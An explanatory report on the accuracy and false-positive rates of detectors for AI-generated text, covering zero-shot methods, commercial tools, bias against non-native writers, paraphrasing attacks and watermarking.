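# Accuracy and false-positive rates of detectors for AI-generated text

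## How detectors work and how their errors are counted

A detector for AI-generated text is a program that reads a passage and estimates whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, gives every possible next word a probability and writes by drawing words from those probabilities. Teachers run detectors on essays, websites run them on reviews and forum posts, and scientific conferences have begun to run them on papers. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, mention that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers in 2026, before any review, because the commercial detector Pangram had flagged too much of their text. Because a mistake in that setting affects a particular person, it matters how often a detector errs, and even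 more whether it wrongly flags human writing or misses AI writing.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most detectors give a passage a numerical score and compare it with a threshold. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, sets out the usual convention, in which a score at or above the threshold means "AI-generated".

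The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags as AI-generated. The true-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of AI-generated texts that it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share that it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging a text lowers both the false-positive rate and the detection rate. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero but also a detection rate of zero.

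Vendors and newspapers tend to quote a single "accuracy" figure, which combines two kinds of error, flagging human text and missing machine text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported an accuracy of about 95% for the detector OpenAI released that year for its language model GPT-2. The test set had 5,000 human-written web texts and 5,000 GPT-2 texts, so the detector misclassified about 500. Its false-positive rate could have been anywhere from zero, if all the errors were missed GPT-2 texts, to about 10%, if all were human texts. Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. If one essay in ten is machine-written, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate.

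Researchers mostly report AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate (TPR) against the false-positive rate (FPR) at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A stricter measure is TPR at 1% FPR, the share of AI texts the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of human texts.

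### What a flag is worth

None of these measures answers the question a teacher has, which is how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written. That depends on the base rate, the share of AI-generated texts among all the texts being checked. Suppose 10,000 essays come in, 10% of them AI-written, and the detector catches 90% of those. It flags 900 of the 1,000 AI essays. What happens to the other 9,000 decides the value of a flag:

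| False-positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9 | 99% |

In general, with base rate b:

share of flags that are right = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

The table makes detectors look better than they are, because a real detector catches fewer AI essays as its threshold rises. But this reduces the share of correct flags only slightly. A detector that caught only half the AI essays at a 0.1% false-positive rate would still be right in 98% of its flags. For anyone who plans to act on a flag, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate.

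The base rate, meaning the share of texts that are AI-written, matters just as much, and users rarely know it. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes an imaginary detector that catches 95% of AI essays and flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, its flags are right 95% of the time. If 1% are, its flags are right about 16% of the time. A display reading "98% AI-generated" therefore need not mean a 98% chance that a machine wrote the text. Schnell notes that the number could be a rescaled score or the fraction of sentences that look machine-made, and that even a true probability would depend on an assumed base rate.

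Saha and colleagues calculate that even a 0.1% false-positive rate could mean 75 wrongful accusations at the scale of NeurIPS 2025, which had more than 75,000 peer reviews.

### Perplexity and the families of detectors

Many detectors start from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text's words are to a language model. The model reads the text from left to right, and at each step one looks up the probability it had given to the word that actually came next. The logarithm of perplexity is the average surprise:

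log PPL(x) = −(1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier words)

L is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Predictable text has low perplexity, and a model that draws its words from its own probabilities tends to produce predictable text.

Machine-generated text tends to have lower perplexity than human text, but this varies by model. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of more than six million texts generated by eleven models in eight kinds of writing. Measured with the model LLaMA 7B, the human texts had a mean perplexity of 9.1, compared with 3.4 for ChatGPT, 5.0 for GPT-4 and 14.0 for MPT-30B. A detector that used perplexity alone would therefore, on average, rate MPT-30B's texts as more likely to be human than the human texts.

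A zero-shot detector directly uses the probabilities a language model assigns to words, without training on labelled examples. A trained classifier learns to distinguish human from AI text using labelled examples of both. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the model's operator adds to its word choices during generation so that a matching test can detect it later.

OpenAI's 2019 detector was a trained classifier. The company built it by further training RoBERTa, a language model better suited to analyzing text than generating it, on GPT-2's output. Its accuracy passed 90% only when texts reached about 100 tokens, or roughly 70 English words. A larger weakness is that a classifier learns to recognize text from the particular models in its training data. When Dugan and colleagues set the larger version of this detector to a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 96% of GPT-2's texts but only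 34% of GPT-4's.

Today's commercial detectors, such as Pangram and GPTZero, learn from very large collections of human texts paired with AI-written counterparts. Saha and colleagues tested both on peer reviews, using human reviews from 2017 or earlier and AI reviews by models that included GPT-4o and GPT-5. Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones. GPTZero identified 95.8% and labelled 1% of the human reviews as AI. The best zero-shot detector in the test, Fast-DetectGPT, identified 70% and flagged 0.2% of the human reviews. The commercial figures call for caution because the human reviews come from a public dataset that the companies may have trained on.

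### DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

The zero-shot detectors still deserve a close look, because anyone can inspect them and because most published error rates concern them.

DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, introduced in January 2023, rests on a guess about what small edits do. If a model wrote a passage, the passage should sit near a local peak of that model's probability, so almost any rewording makes it less probable. A person's passage sits on no such peak, and rewording may push its probability either way. To test a text, DetectGPT blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and has a second model, T5, fill the gaps. It does this about 100 times. The suspected model then scores the original and all the altered copies, and the detector computes

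d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where x is the original, x̃ is an altered copy and p is the probability under the suspected model. Dividing d by the spread of the copies' log-probabilities gives the final score. A large positive value points to a machine.

The test set paired human-written news articles with text that five open models generated from each article's first 30 tokens. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.95 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. The best earlier zero-shot method reached 0.81 on GPT-NeoX. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the detector scored only 0.79 for GPT-NeoX. For GPT-3 and Jurassic-2, two much larger commercial models of the day, it averaged 0.83 across news, stories and medical answers, about the same as the 0.82 of OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector.

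DetectGPT had two practical troubles. It works best with the probabilities of the very model under suspicion, which ChatGPT did not make available, and scoring a hundred copies of every text is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the copies. Their method leaves the passage as it stands and asks, at each position, which other words the model might have put there given the actual words before it. One pass through the model supplies all those probabilities, so drawing 10,000 sets of alternative words costs almost nothing. The score is

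d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

with μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the alternatives' log-probabilities. Human texts cluster around 0 and machine texts around 3. A job that took DetectGPT some 22 hours took the new method about four minutes.

Fast-DetectGPT was also more accurate than DetectGPT. Its average AUROC on five open models was 0.99 when the generating model did the scoring. With small open models as scorers, Bao and colleagues report 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4, compared with DetectGPT's 0.82 and 0.62. On short stories, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The reported figure for GPT-4 is 89%, but at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. At the full 10%, if one text in ten were AI-generated, as in the example above, about half of all flags would be wrong.

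Binoculars followed in January 2024. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, begin from what they call the capybara problem. Ask a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the answer will contain words that rarely meet. A detector that sees the answer without the request finds it surprising, and so takes it for human. The remedy is to ask how surprising the text is compared with how surprising any text in that spot would be. Binoculars uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, and divides:

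B(x) = log PPL(x) / log X-PPL(x)

Binoculars divides a text's log-perplexity under Falcon-7B-Instruct by its cross-perplexity. Log-perplexity measures the average surprise of the actual words, and cross-perplexity measures the average surprise expected under the same model if Falcon-7B had chosen each next word. Unusual subject matter raises both, so the ratio stays about the same. Low scores indicate machine text. A GPT-4 passage about a capybara, for example, scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901. Fast-DetectGPT also compares actual with expected surprise, but it subtracts instead of dividing.

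Hans and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, Binoculars detected 93% of the creative writing, 95% of the news articles and 98% of the student essays generated by ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version). The news set had 2,500 human texts, and 0.01% of 2,500 is a quarter of a text, so in practice the figure means that Binoculars flagged none of them. That result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

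The same paper shows how quickly detection rates can change with the generating model. Binoculars caught about 90% of the GPT-4 answers in an existing collection of prompts and responses. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of the same prompts in March 2024, Binoculars caught 54 of the 129 new answers (42%). It also wrongly classes the US Constitution as machine-written, because language models have memorised famous texts and can easily predict their wording.

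These are results of 2023 and 2024, on models that have long since had successors.

### Why a high AUROC does not mean few false positives

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, including many that would be impractical to use. False-positive rates below 1% take up only one hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so a detector could catch no AI-generated text at those rates, catch all of it at higher rates, and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

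A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most machine-written texts at a very low false-positive rate. Hans and colleagues tried Binoculars with other pairs of models, and one pair had an AUROC of 0.997 but caught only 32% of the machine texts at a 0.1% false-positive rate and 0.3% at a 0.01% rate. Another pair with the same AUROC caught 60% and 21% at those rates.

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on the threshold in use. Many detectors return a score between 0 and 1, and 0.5 seems a natural threshold. When Dugan and colleagues applied it to nearly 15,000 human texts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of them, a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers flagged 15.8%, and Binoculars and GPTZero flagged almost none. The Binoculars result mostly reflects its scale, since a threshold near 0.09 on the benchmark's version of its score was already enough to lower the false-positive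 rate to 5%.

The right threshold also depends on the kind of writing. To hold the trained classifier RADAR at a 5% false-positive rate, Dugan and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.016 for recipes and 0.997 for film reviews.

The usual way to control false positives is to score texts known to be human and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them score above it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) uses the 99th percentile of human scores, for a 1% false-positive rate. At that threshold, the detector Binoculars catches 74% of unaltered machine texts from the RAID benchmark. But the false-positive rate holds only for human texts like those in the calibration set, so *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reports both the target rate and the rate measured on new texts.

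At strict settings, a detector's false-positive rate on new texts can differ considerably from the rate it was calibrated to. In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) calibrated detectors to a 0.1% false-positive rate on 3,000 human texts, so each threshold depended on about three texts. On 7,521 new human texts, Binoculars flagged seven, close to the target, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21, nearly three times the target. In Fast-DetectGPT's worst category of writing, the results were consistent with a rate as high as 1.4%. Binoculars detected 41% of the machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT 60%, though most of these texts had been deliberately altered to escape detection. When Cui and colleagues replaced the two Falcon models inside Binoculars with a newer pair, Gemma-4-12B, and recalibrated to 0.1%, it detected under 1% of the same machine texts.

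## 2023: vendors' claims, independent tests and non-native writers

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by the following spring teachers could choose among more than a dozen detectors. Most of the companies behind them advertised high accuracy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was more candid about the AI Text Classifier, a free detector it released on 31 January 2023. Its announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the tool labelled 26% of the AI-written texts "likely AI-written" and wrongly labelled 9% of the human-written texts as AI-written.

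If 1,000 of 10,000 essays were AI-written, those rates would produce 260 correct flags and 810 false ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. A challenge set is presumably harder to classify than ordinary essays, so the tool may have been more accurate in class, but the announcement includes no figures for that.

The classifier was a language model that OpenAI had further trained on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, much worse in languages other than English, and unreliable on computer code. AI text could evade it after editing, and on text unlike its training data it was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer. Some texts, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, are the same whether a person or an AI writes them, so no detector can identify their source.

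On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the tool because of its low accuracy. The education organisations Quill.org and CommonLit also closed their AI Writing Check, saying that generative AI had become too sophisticated to detect, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023).

### Turnitin's "less than 1%"

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, made much stronger claims. Turnitin (2023) announced in February that its detector, in the company's own laboratory, identified 97% of ChatGPT and GPT-3 writing at a false-positive rate below 1%. When the detector went live in April, the company's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said it flags text only when "98 percent sure" (eSchool News, *Turnitin Turns On AI Writing Detection Capabilities for Educators and Institutions*, 2023). The share of flags that are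 correct, however, depends on how many papers are AI-written. At a detection rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1%, 98% of flags would be correct only if about a third of all papers were AI-written.

Turnitin (2023) reported in May, after seven weeks of real use, that its detector's results in the field differed from those in the laboratory. The company had run 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT through the detector and found more false positives among papers where the tool put the share of AI writing below 20%. Other false positives clustered in the first and last few sentences of a document. In response, Turnitin raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words, changed how the tool treats openings and endings, and put an asterisk beside any score under 20%.

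After these changes, "less than 1%" referred only to the document-level false-positive rate, the share of human-written papers that the detector scores as more than 20% AI writing. A human-written paper with a score of 15% does not count as an error. Turnitin did not disclose how often such low scores are wrong, as the education news site K-12 Dive pointed out. By mid-May the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions and scored 9.6% of them, about 3.7 million, above 20%. At a 1% false-positive rate, up to 385,000 of those flags, roughly one in ten, could be false.

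Turnitin also published a misleadingly named "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%. This is the share of highlighted sentences that a person wrote, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of human-written sentences that the tool highlights. If the tool highlights 10% of all sentences, the wrongly highlighted ones make up only 0.4% of the total. More than half of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to AI writing, and only 10% were not near any. The 4% therefore mostly reflects documents of mixed authorship and doesn't apply to a paper that a student wrote alone, where every highlighted sentence is an error.

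In July 2024 the company stopped showing scores from 1% to 19% altogether, according to its release notes, *AI writing detection model*. This protects honest students, but it also lets some AI text through. A 3,000-word essay with 500 words from a chatbot is 17% AI-written, so it would get no percentage even if the detector found all 500. In a statement quoted in Luckhurst's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, Turnitin describes missing some AI text as a deliberate trade-off and repeats its claim of under 1% false positives. The release notes list updates in October 2025 and February 2026 that improve detection while keeping the false-positive rate "low", but they don't give the rate.

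### Fourteen tools and 54 documents

*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca et al., 2023) reports an independent test of 14 tools, including Turnitin, GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier, by academics who work on plagiarism and academic integrity. They ran the test between March and May 2023. Nine researchers each prepared six documents. They kept the human-written ones off the internet and out of email so that no language model could have trained on them. The AI texts came from the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT.

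| Kind of document (nine of each) | Average accuracy, fully correct verdicts only | Average accuracy, half credit for partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written in English | 94% | 95% |
| Human-written in another language, machine-translated | 69% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, first set | 63% | 71% |
| ChatGPT, second set | 70% | 74% |
| ChatGPT, then edited by hand | 30% | 39% |
| ChatGPT, then paraphrased by the program Quillbot | 15% | 22% |

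Many tools gave hedged answers such as "possibly AI-generated", so the researchers placed each verdict on a five-step scale from fully right to fully wrong and scored it by three methods. The first counted only fully correct verdicts. The second also gave half a point for a partly correct one. The third gave 16 points for a fully correct verdict and halved the points at each step down, to 1 for a fully wrong one. Turnitin came first under all three methods, with 76%, 79% and 81%. The paper's statement that every tool scored below 80% is therefore incorrect under the third method, though that method is generous, since a tool that was wrong about everything would still score 6%.

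These totals are a poor measure of false accusations. Two thirds of the documents were AI-generated and half of those were disguised, so a low score mostly reflects missed AI text. The tools tended to classify text as human. Thirteen of the 14 flagged none of the nine English documents that people had written, while on average the tools missed about a fifth of the unaltered ChatGPT texts. Content at Scale, a detector for marketing copy, recognised none of the 36 AI texts but still scored 33%, because people had written a third of the documents.

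In 2023 GPTZero's website called it "The Global Standard for AI Detection", and Weber-Wulff and colleagues count it among four companies that claimed to be the best on the market. In their test it flagged 9 of the 18 human-written documents, three of the nine written in English and six of the nine translated into English. They write that half of GPTZero's positive verdicts would be false accusations, but 50% is the share of human-written documents that it flagged. It also flagged 33 of the 36 AI texts, more than any other tool, so about one flag in five was false (9 of 42). The point scores show that all nine false flags were the milder verdict, "may include parts written by AI". That verdict is not clearly wrong for the translated documents, because DeepL or Google Translate had chosen the English words.

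A larger comparison of ChatGPT's answers with students' answers in 32 university courses shows the same trade-off between two kinds of error. GPTZero missed 32% of the AI answers on average and OpenAI's classifier missed 49%, according to the review *AI for scientific integrity*.

Turnitin's results in the 14-tool test were consistent with its launch claims. It flagged all 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts and none of the 18 human-written ones, though it missed ten of the 18 disguised texts. But 18 human-written documents are too few to check a claimed false-positive rate of 1%, because a result of no false flags is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Turnitin also knew that the documents were part of a test, and its software could process them in full, while several of the free tools processed only the opening part.

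### The Workado case

Content at Scale, the tool that missed all 36 AI texts, later became the subject of a deceptive-advertising case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By October 2023 the company, now called Workado, was advertising an accuracy of 98.3%. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built the model behind the detector for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from tests on academic text. On other kinds of writing, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected 53.2% of the AI texts.

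When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it called the 53% an "accuracy rate" and said the product was no better than a coin toss. But the 53% is a detection rate, the share of AI texts that the model flagged. A coin toss would also flag half of the human texts, and this model probably flagged far fewer, given its 74.5% accuracy on a mixture of human and AI text. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, its false-positive rate was about 4%. The charge does not depend on the coin-toss comparison, because Workado sold the tool for marketing text but quoted a result for scholarly abstracts.

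In August 2025, the FTC finalized its order prohibiting Workado from advertising the accuracy of a detector without competent and reliable evidence. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*.

### Ninety-one TOEFL essays

A low average false-positive rate can hide a high one for a particular group of writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign learners. For comparison, they also tested 88 essays by US eighth-graders. In the published version, whose figures Schnell quotes, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the US essays. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of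 the 91 were flagged by at least one.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, which lowers perplexity, and many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

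The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average share of essays flagged fell from 61.3% to 11.6%. They also asked ChatGPT to simplify the US essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the share flagged rose from about 5% to about 57%. The first result is more convincing evidence that vocabulary affects flagging, because ChatGPT had written part of those essays, which should have raised the share flagged. In the second experiment, simpler words and ChatGPT's involvement would both be expected to raise the share, so the increase cannot be attributed to vocabulary alone.

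Prompting for more sophisticated language also made entirely machine-generated text harder to detect. For 31 college admission essays written by ChatGPT, the highest detection rate among the seven tools fell from 100% to 13% after a second prompt to elevate the text with literary language. For scientific abstracts, a request for advanced technical language reduced the highest rate from 68% to 28%.

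It is unclear how widely the 61% figure applies, because both samples were small and most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The two groups of essays also differed in the writers' first language and age, the task and the source, so comparing Chinese test-takers with American 13-year-olds cannot show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Liang and colleagues looked for support in 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, all submitted before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.033), and an author's country only roughly indicates their first language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, make the same objection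 to a later study that treated US affiliation as a sign of native English.

### Commercial detectors and the bias finding

Turnitin's detector was not among the seven tested, but the same question applied to it. Turnitin's launch document, *AI writing FAQs* (2023), describes a classifier that looks for highly probable word sequences and says that its training data included writing by second-language learners. In response to the study, Turnitin pointed out that all 91 TOEFL essays had fewer than 150 words, half the minimum its detector accepts.

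The company then ran its own test on public collections of student writing, with up to 2,000 texts each for native and non-native writers in two length bands. For texts of 300 words or more, it found no statistically significant difference. Pangram, a competitor that later used the same collections, gives the two rates as 1.4% for non-native and 1.3% for native writers. For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was wider and the false-positive rate was well above the 1% target. The reply therefore supports part of the original finding, since Turnitin's own detector showed the bias on short texts, which its minimum length excludes. The result for longer texts is reassuring but imprecise, because a test with 2,000 texts in each group could easily miss a real gap of half a percentage point.

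Pangram reports much lower rates for its own detector. It tested 25,021 texts by learners of English, which it says it kept out of training, and the detector wrongly flagged eight, an overall false-positive rate of 0.032%. None of the eight was among Liang's 91 essays. Pangram calls this rate not significantly higher than its general rate of 0.01%. That is doubtful, because at 0.01% a sample of this size would have two or three false flags on average, and the chance of eight or more would be below 1%. Even so, the measured rate is only about one wrongly flagged text in 3,000.

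These two tests of commercial detectors on comparable non-native essays point to a small problem or none. But both come from the companies that sell the detectors, and Turnitin has changed its model several times since its test.

### Later research on open detectors

Schnell describes a study by Jiang and colleagues that suggests one way to avoid the bias. They built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school, using perplexity among other features. The detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, and the researchers found no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. A detector that uses perplexity can therefore avoid the bias if it is trained on essays from the same exam and the same mix of writers as the essays it checks. A teacher who uses an off-the-shelf tool on essays about another subject can't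 assume the same result.

The largest study since then is *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, August 2026). It used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each in its original version and in a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. Because the author and content stay the same, any change in a detector's score comes from the editing. The study tested 13 openly available detectors in their standard configurations. The false-positive rates below are for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the study treats as free of AI writing.

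| Detector | Type | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | word statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector | trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |

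A detector that flags every manuscript has a useless threshold rather than a bias against particular authors. Poorly set thresholds probably explain much of the spread from 0% to 100%. Fast-DetectGPT's rate of 25.2% is close to the 23.2% that Dugan and colleagues measured on general human text at a threshold of 0.5. The study also cannot measure a gap between native and non-native authors, because it has no manuscripts by native authors.

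The study can test the explanation by vocabulary, but its results conflict. If detectors are more likely to flag non-native phrasing, a native editor's corrections should lower the number of flags. They did with MAGE but raised it with Fast-DetectGPT, so authors who had paid for better English became more likely to be falsely flagged. Heavier editing went with larger shifts, but only seven of the 13 detectors shifted enough to matter in practice. The sizes of these shifts are also uncertain, because the paper gives the drop in MAGE's false-positive rate for the same period as 9.1 percentage points in one place and 13.0 in another. One of the three authors, Gahye Jeong, works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

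Researchers have begun to ask the same question about other groups. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, followed up reports of false accusations from autistic students and academics. They ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of those from the general forums. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words to remove the effect of length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

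The difference is statistically significant but small, at about five posts in a thousand, and it comes from one detector built for GPT-2. The forum is also only a rough sign of who is autistic, and some of the newer posts may really be AI-written. The same 2019 detector flagged 93% of the manuscripts in the study by Park and colleagues, a far higher share than of the Reddit posts, so the kind of text, or the way each team set up the detector, must matter far more than the difference between the two groups of Reddit users. Predictable wording does not explain the Reddit result, because the posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity than the others.

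## Paraphrasing, watermarks and edited text

Most of the detection rates above are for unedited AI text. But people also rewrite AI text, by hand or with another program, and many use AI to rewrite their own text. In the 2023 test of 14 tools, paraphrasing ChatGPT's text with the program Quillbot cut the tools' average accuracy on it from around two thirds to 15%.

### Paraphrasing and ordinary detectors

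In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER to test detectors against paraphrased text. They matched paragraphs from different English translations of the same foreign novels, then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model to turn one version into another. DIPPER rewrites whole paragraphs, and two settings control how many words it changes and how far it reorders the content.

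At a 1% false-positive rate, DetectGPT, the zero-shot detector that compares a text with slightly altered copies, caught 70.3% of 300-token passages by GPT-2 XL. It caught 28.7% after the mildest DIPPER rewrite and 4.6% after the heaviest. The rewrites mostly preserved the meaning, with 94% of the heavily rewritten passages scoring above the level typical of human paraphrases on an automatic measure of similarity.

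Paraphrasing was less decisive than the fall from 70% to 5% suggests, because DetectGPT was already failing on newer models. Before any rewriting, it caught only 14.3% of the passages by OPT-13B, a larger open model, and none by GPT-3.5 at a 1% false-positive rate. For GPT-3.5 text, heavy rewriting nearly halved the detection rate of OpenAI's 2023 classifier on Wikipedia-style passages, from 30.0% to 15.6%, but hardly changed it on answers to questions (40.5% to 38.1%).

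A year later, Dugan and colleagues used the same paraphraser in their benchmark, RAID, and got very different results. They tested eight open and four commercial detectors, setting each threshold to flag 5% of human texts, but ZeroGPT's false-positive rate was at least 16.9% at every threshold. The table gives detection rates for six of the other detectors before and after three of the benchmark's eleven alterations.

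| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased by DIPPER | Some words swapped for synonyms | Some letters swapped for look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality (commercial) | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 37.7% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 59.3% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% |
| GLTR (word statistics) | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% | 24.3% |
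| OpenAI's 2019 detector, large version | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 21.3% |

Two of these detectors did markedly better on paraphrased text. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the paraphraser, itself a language model, made the texts more like the machine writing those detectors had learned from. The looser threshold probably also explains some of the difference from Krishna's results. Still, paraphrasing a text once evidently does not defeat detectors in general. The detectors in the table are vulnerable to different alterations, so someone who does not know which detector a reader will use cannot easily tell which alteration would fool it.

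Changing how a model generates text lowered detection rates as much as altering the finished text did. Some open models have a repetition penalty, a setting that makes the model less likely to reuse words. Turning it on lowered detection rates by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, Binoculars detected every GPT-4 text generated by always choosing the most likely word, but only 0.1% of texts from the open model Mistral with random sampling and the penalty on. Detection rates also varied widely between models. GPTZero detected 99.4% of ChatGPT's texts but only 28.9% of those from Mistral's base version, which has not been trained as a chatbot. Part of that gap may come from the repetition penalty, which was on for half of the Mistral texts and is not available for ChatGPT. These gaps matter less to a teacher whose students use ChatGPT's website than to a forum moderator dealing with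 spam from an open model.

### A store of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the company behind a chatbot stores everything the chatbot writes and lets anyone check whether a suspect text is similar to something in the store. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so a search based on meaning rather than style should still find the original.

At a 1% false-positive rate, searching a store of 15 million machine-written passages found the source of 97.3% of DIPPER paraphrases when the store was built from Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% when it was built from Wikipedia. With a store of one million passages, the Wikipedia figure was 90.0%. This decline is a concern because a popular service may answer millions of requests a day and would pass 15 million within days. The search also needs about 50 tokens of text to work well, cannot cover open models that people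 run on their own machines, and requires the company running the model to keep all users' conversations.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) attacked the defence by paraphrasing each passage repeatedly. The search found nearly all passages after one DIPPER rewrite, but under 60% after five.

They also showed how the store could incriminate an innocent writer. If a teacher asks the chatbot to paraphrase a student's own essay, the paraphrase goes into the store, and a later search matches the student's original to it. This worked every time in their tests. The same false match would arise without malice if a student asked a chatbot to reword an essay, disliked the result and handed in the original.

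### How a green-list watermark works

A watermark avoids the store by putting the evidence in the text itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the scheme that most later work takes as its baseline. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token to seed a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The program then raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount, so the model picks them more often. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

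Let γ be the share of the vocabulary that is green, T the number of tokens in the text and G the number of green ones. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green about γT times. The z-score measures how far the actual count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

One sample in the paper has 36 tokens, and a quarter of the vocabulary was green at each step. The expected number of green tokens by chance is 9, but the sample has 28. The z-score is therefore (28 − 9) / √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 19 / 2.6 = 7.3. The probability of a score that high by chance is around one in ten trillion.

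The main advantage of watermarks is that their false-positive rate can be calculated, whereas an ordinary detector's can only be estimated by testing it on human texts. A threshold of z = 4 should flag about 3 human texts in 100,000, regardless of author or style. The calculation assumes that each token is an independent draw. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name thirty times contains thirty green tokens because of one coincidence, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair once.

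At that threshold, the test detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages (roughly 140 words) by OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and flagged none of about 500 human texts. Half the vocabulary was green, and watermarked passages averaged 160 green tokens out of 200. When the watermark favoured green tokens less strongly, the detection rate fell to 77%.

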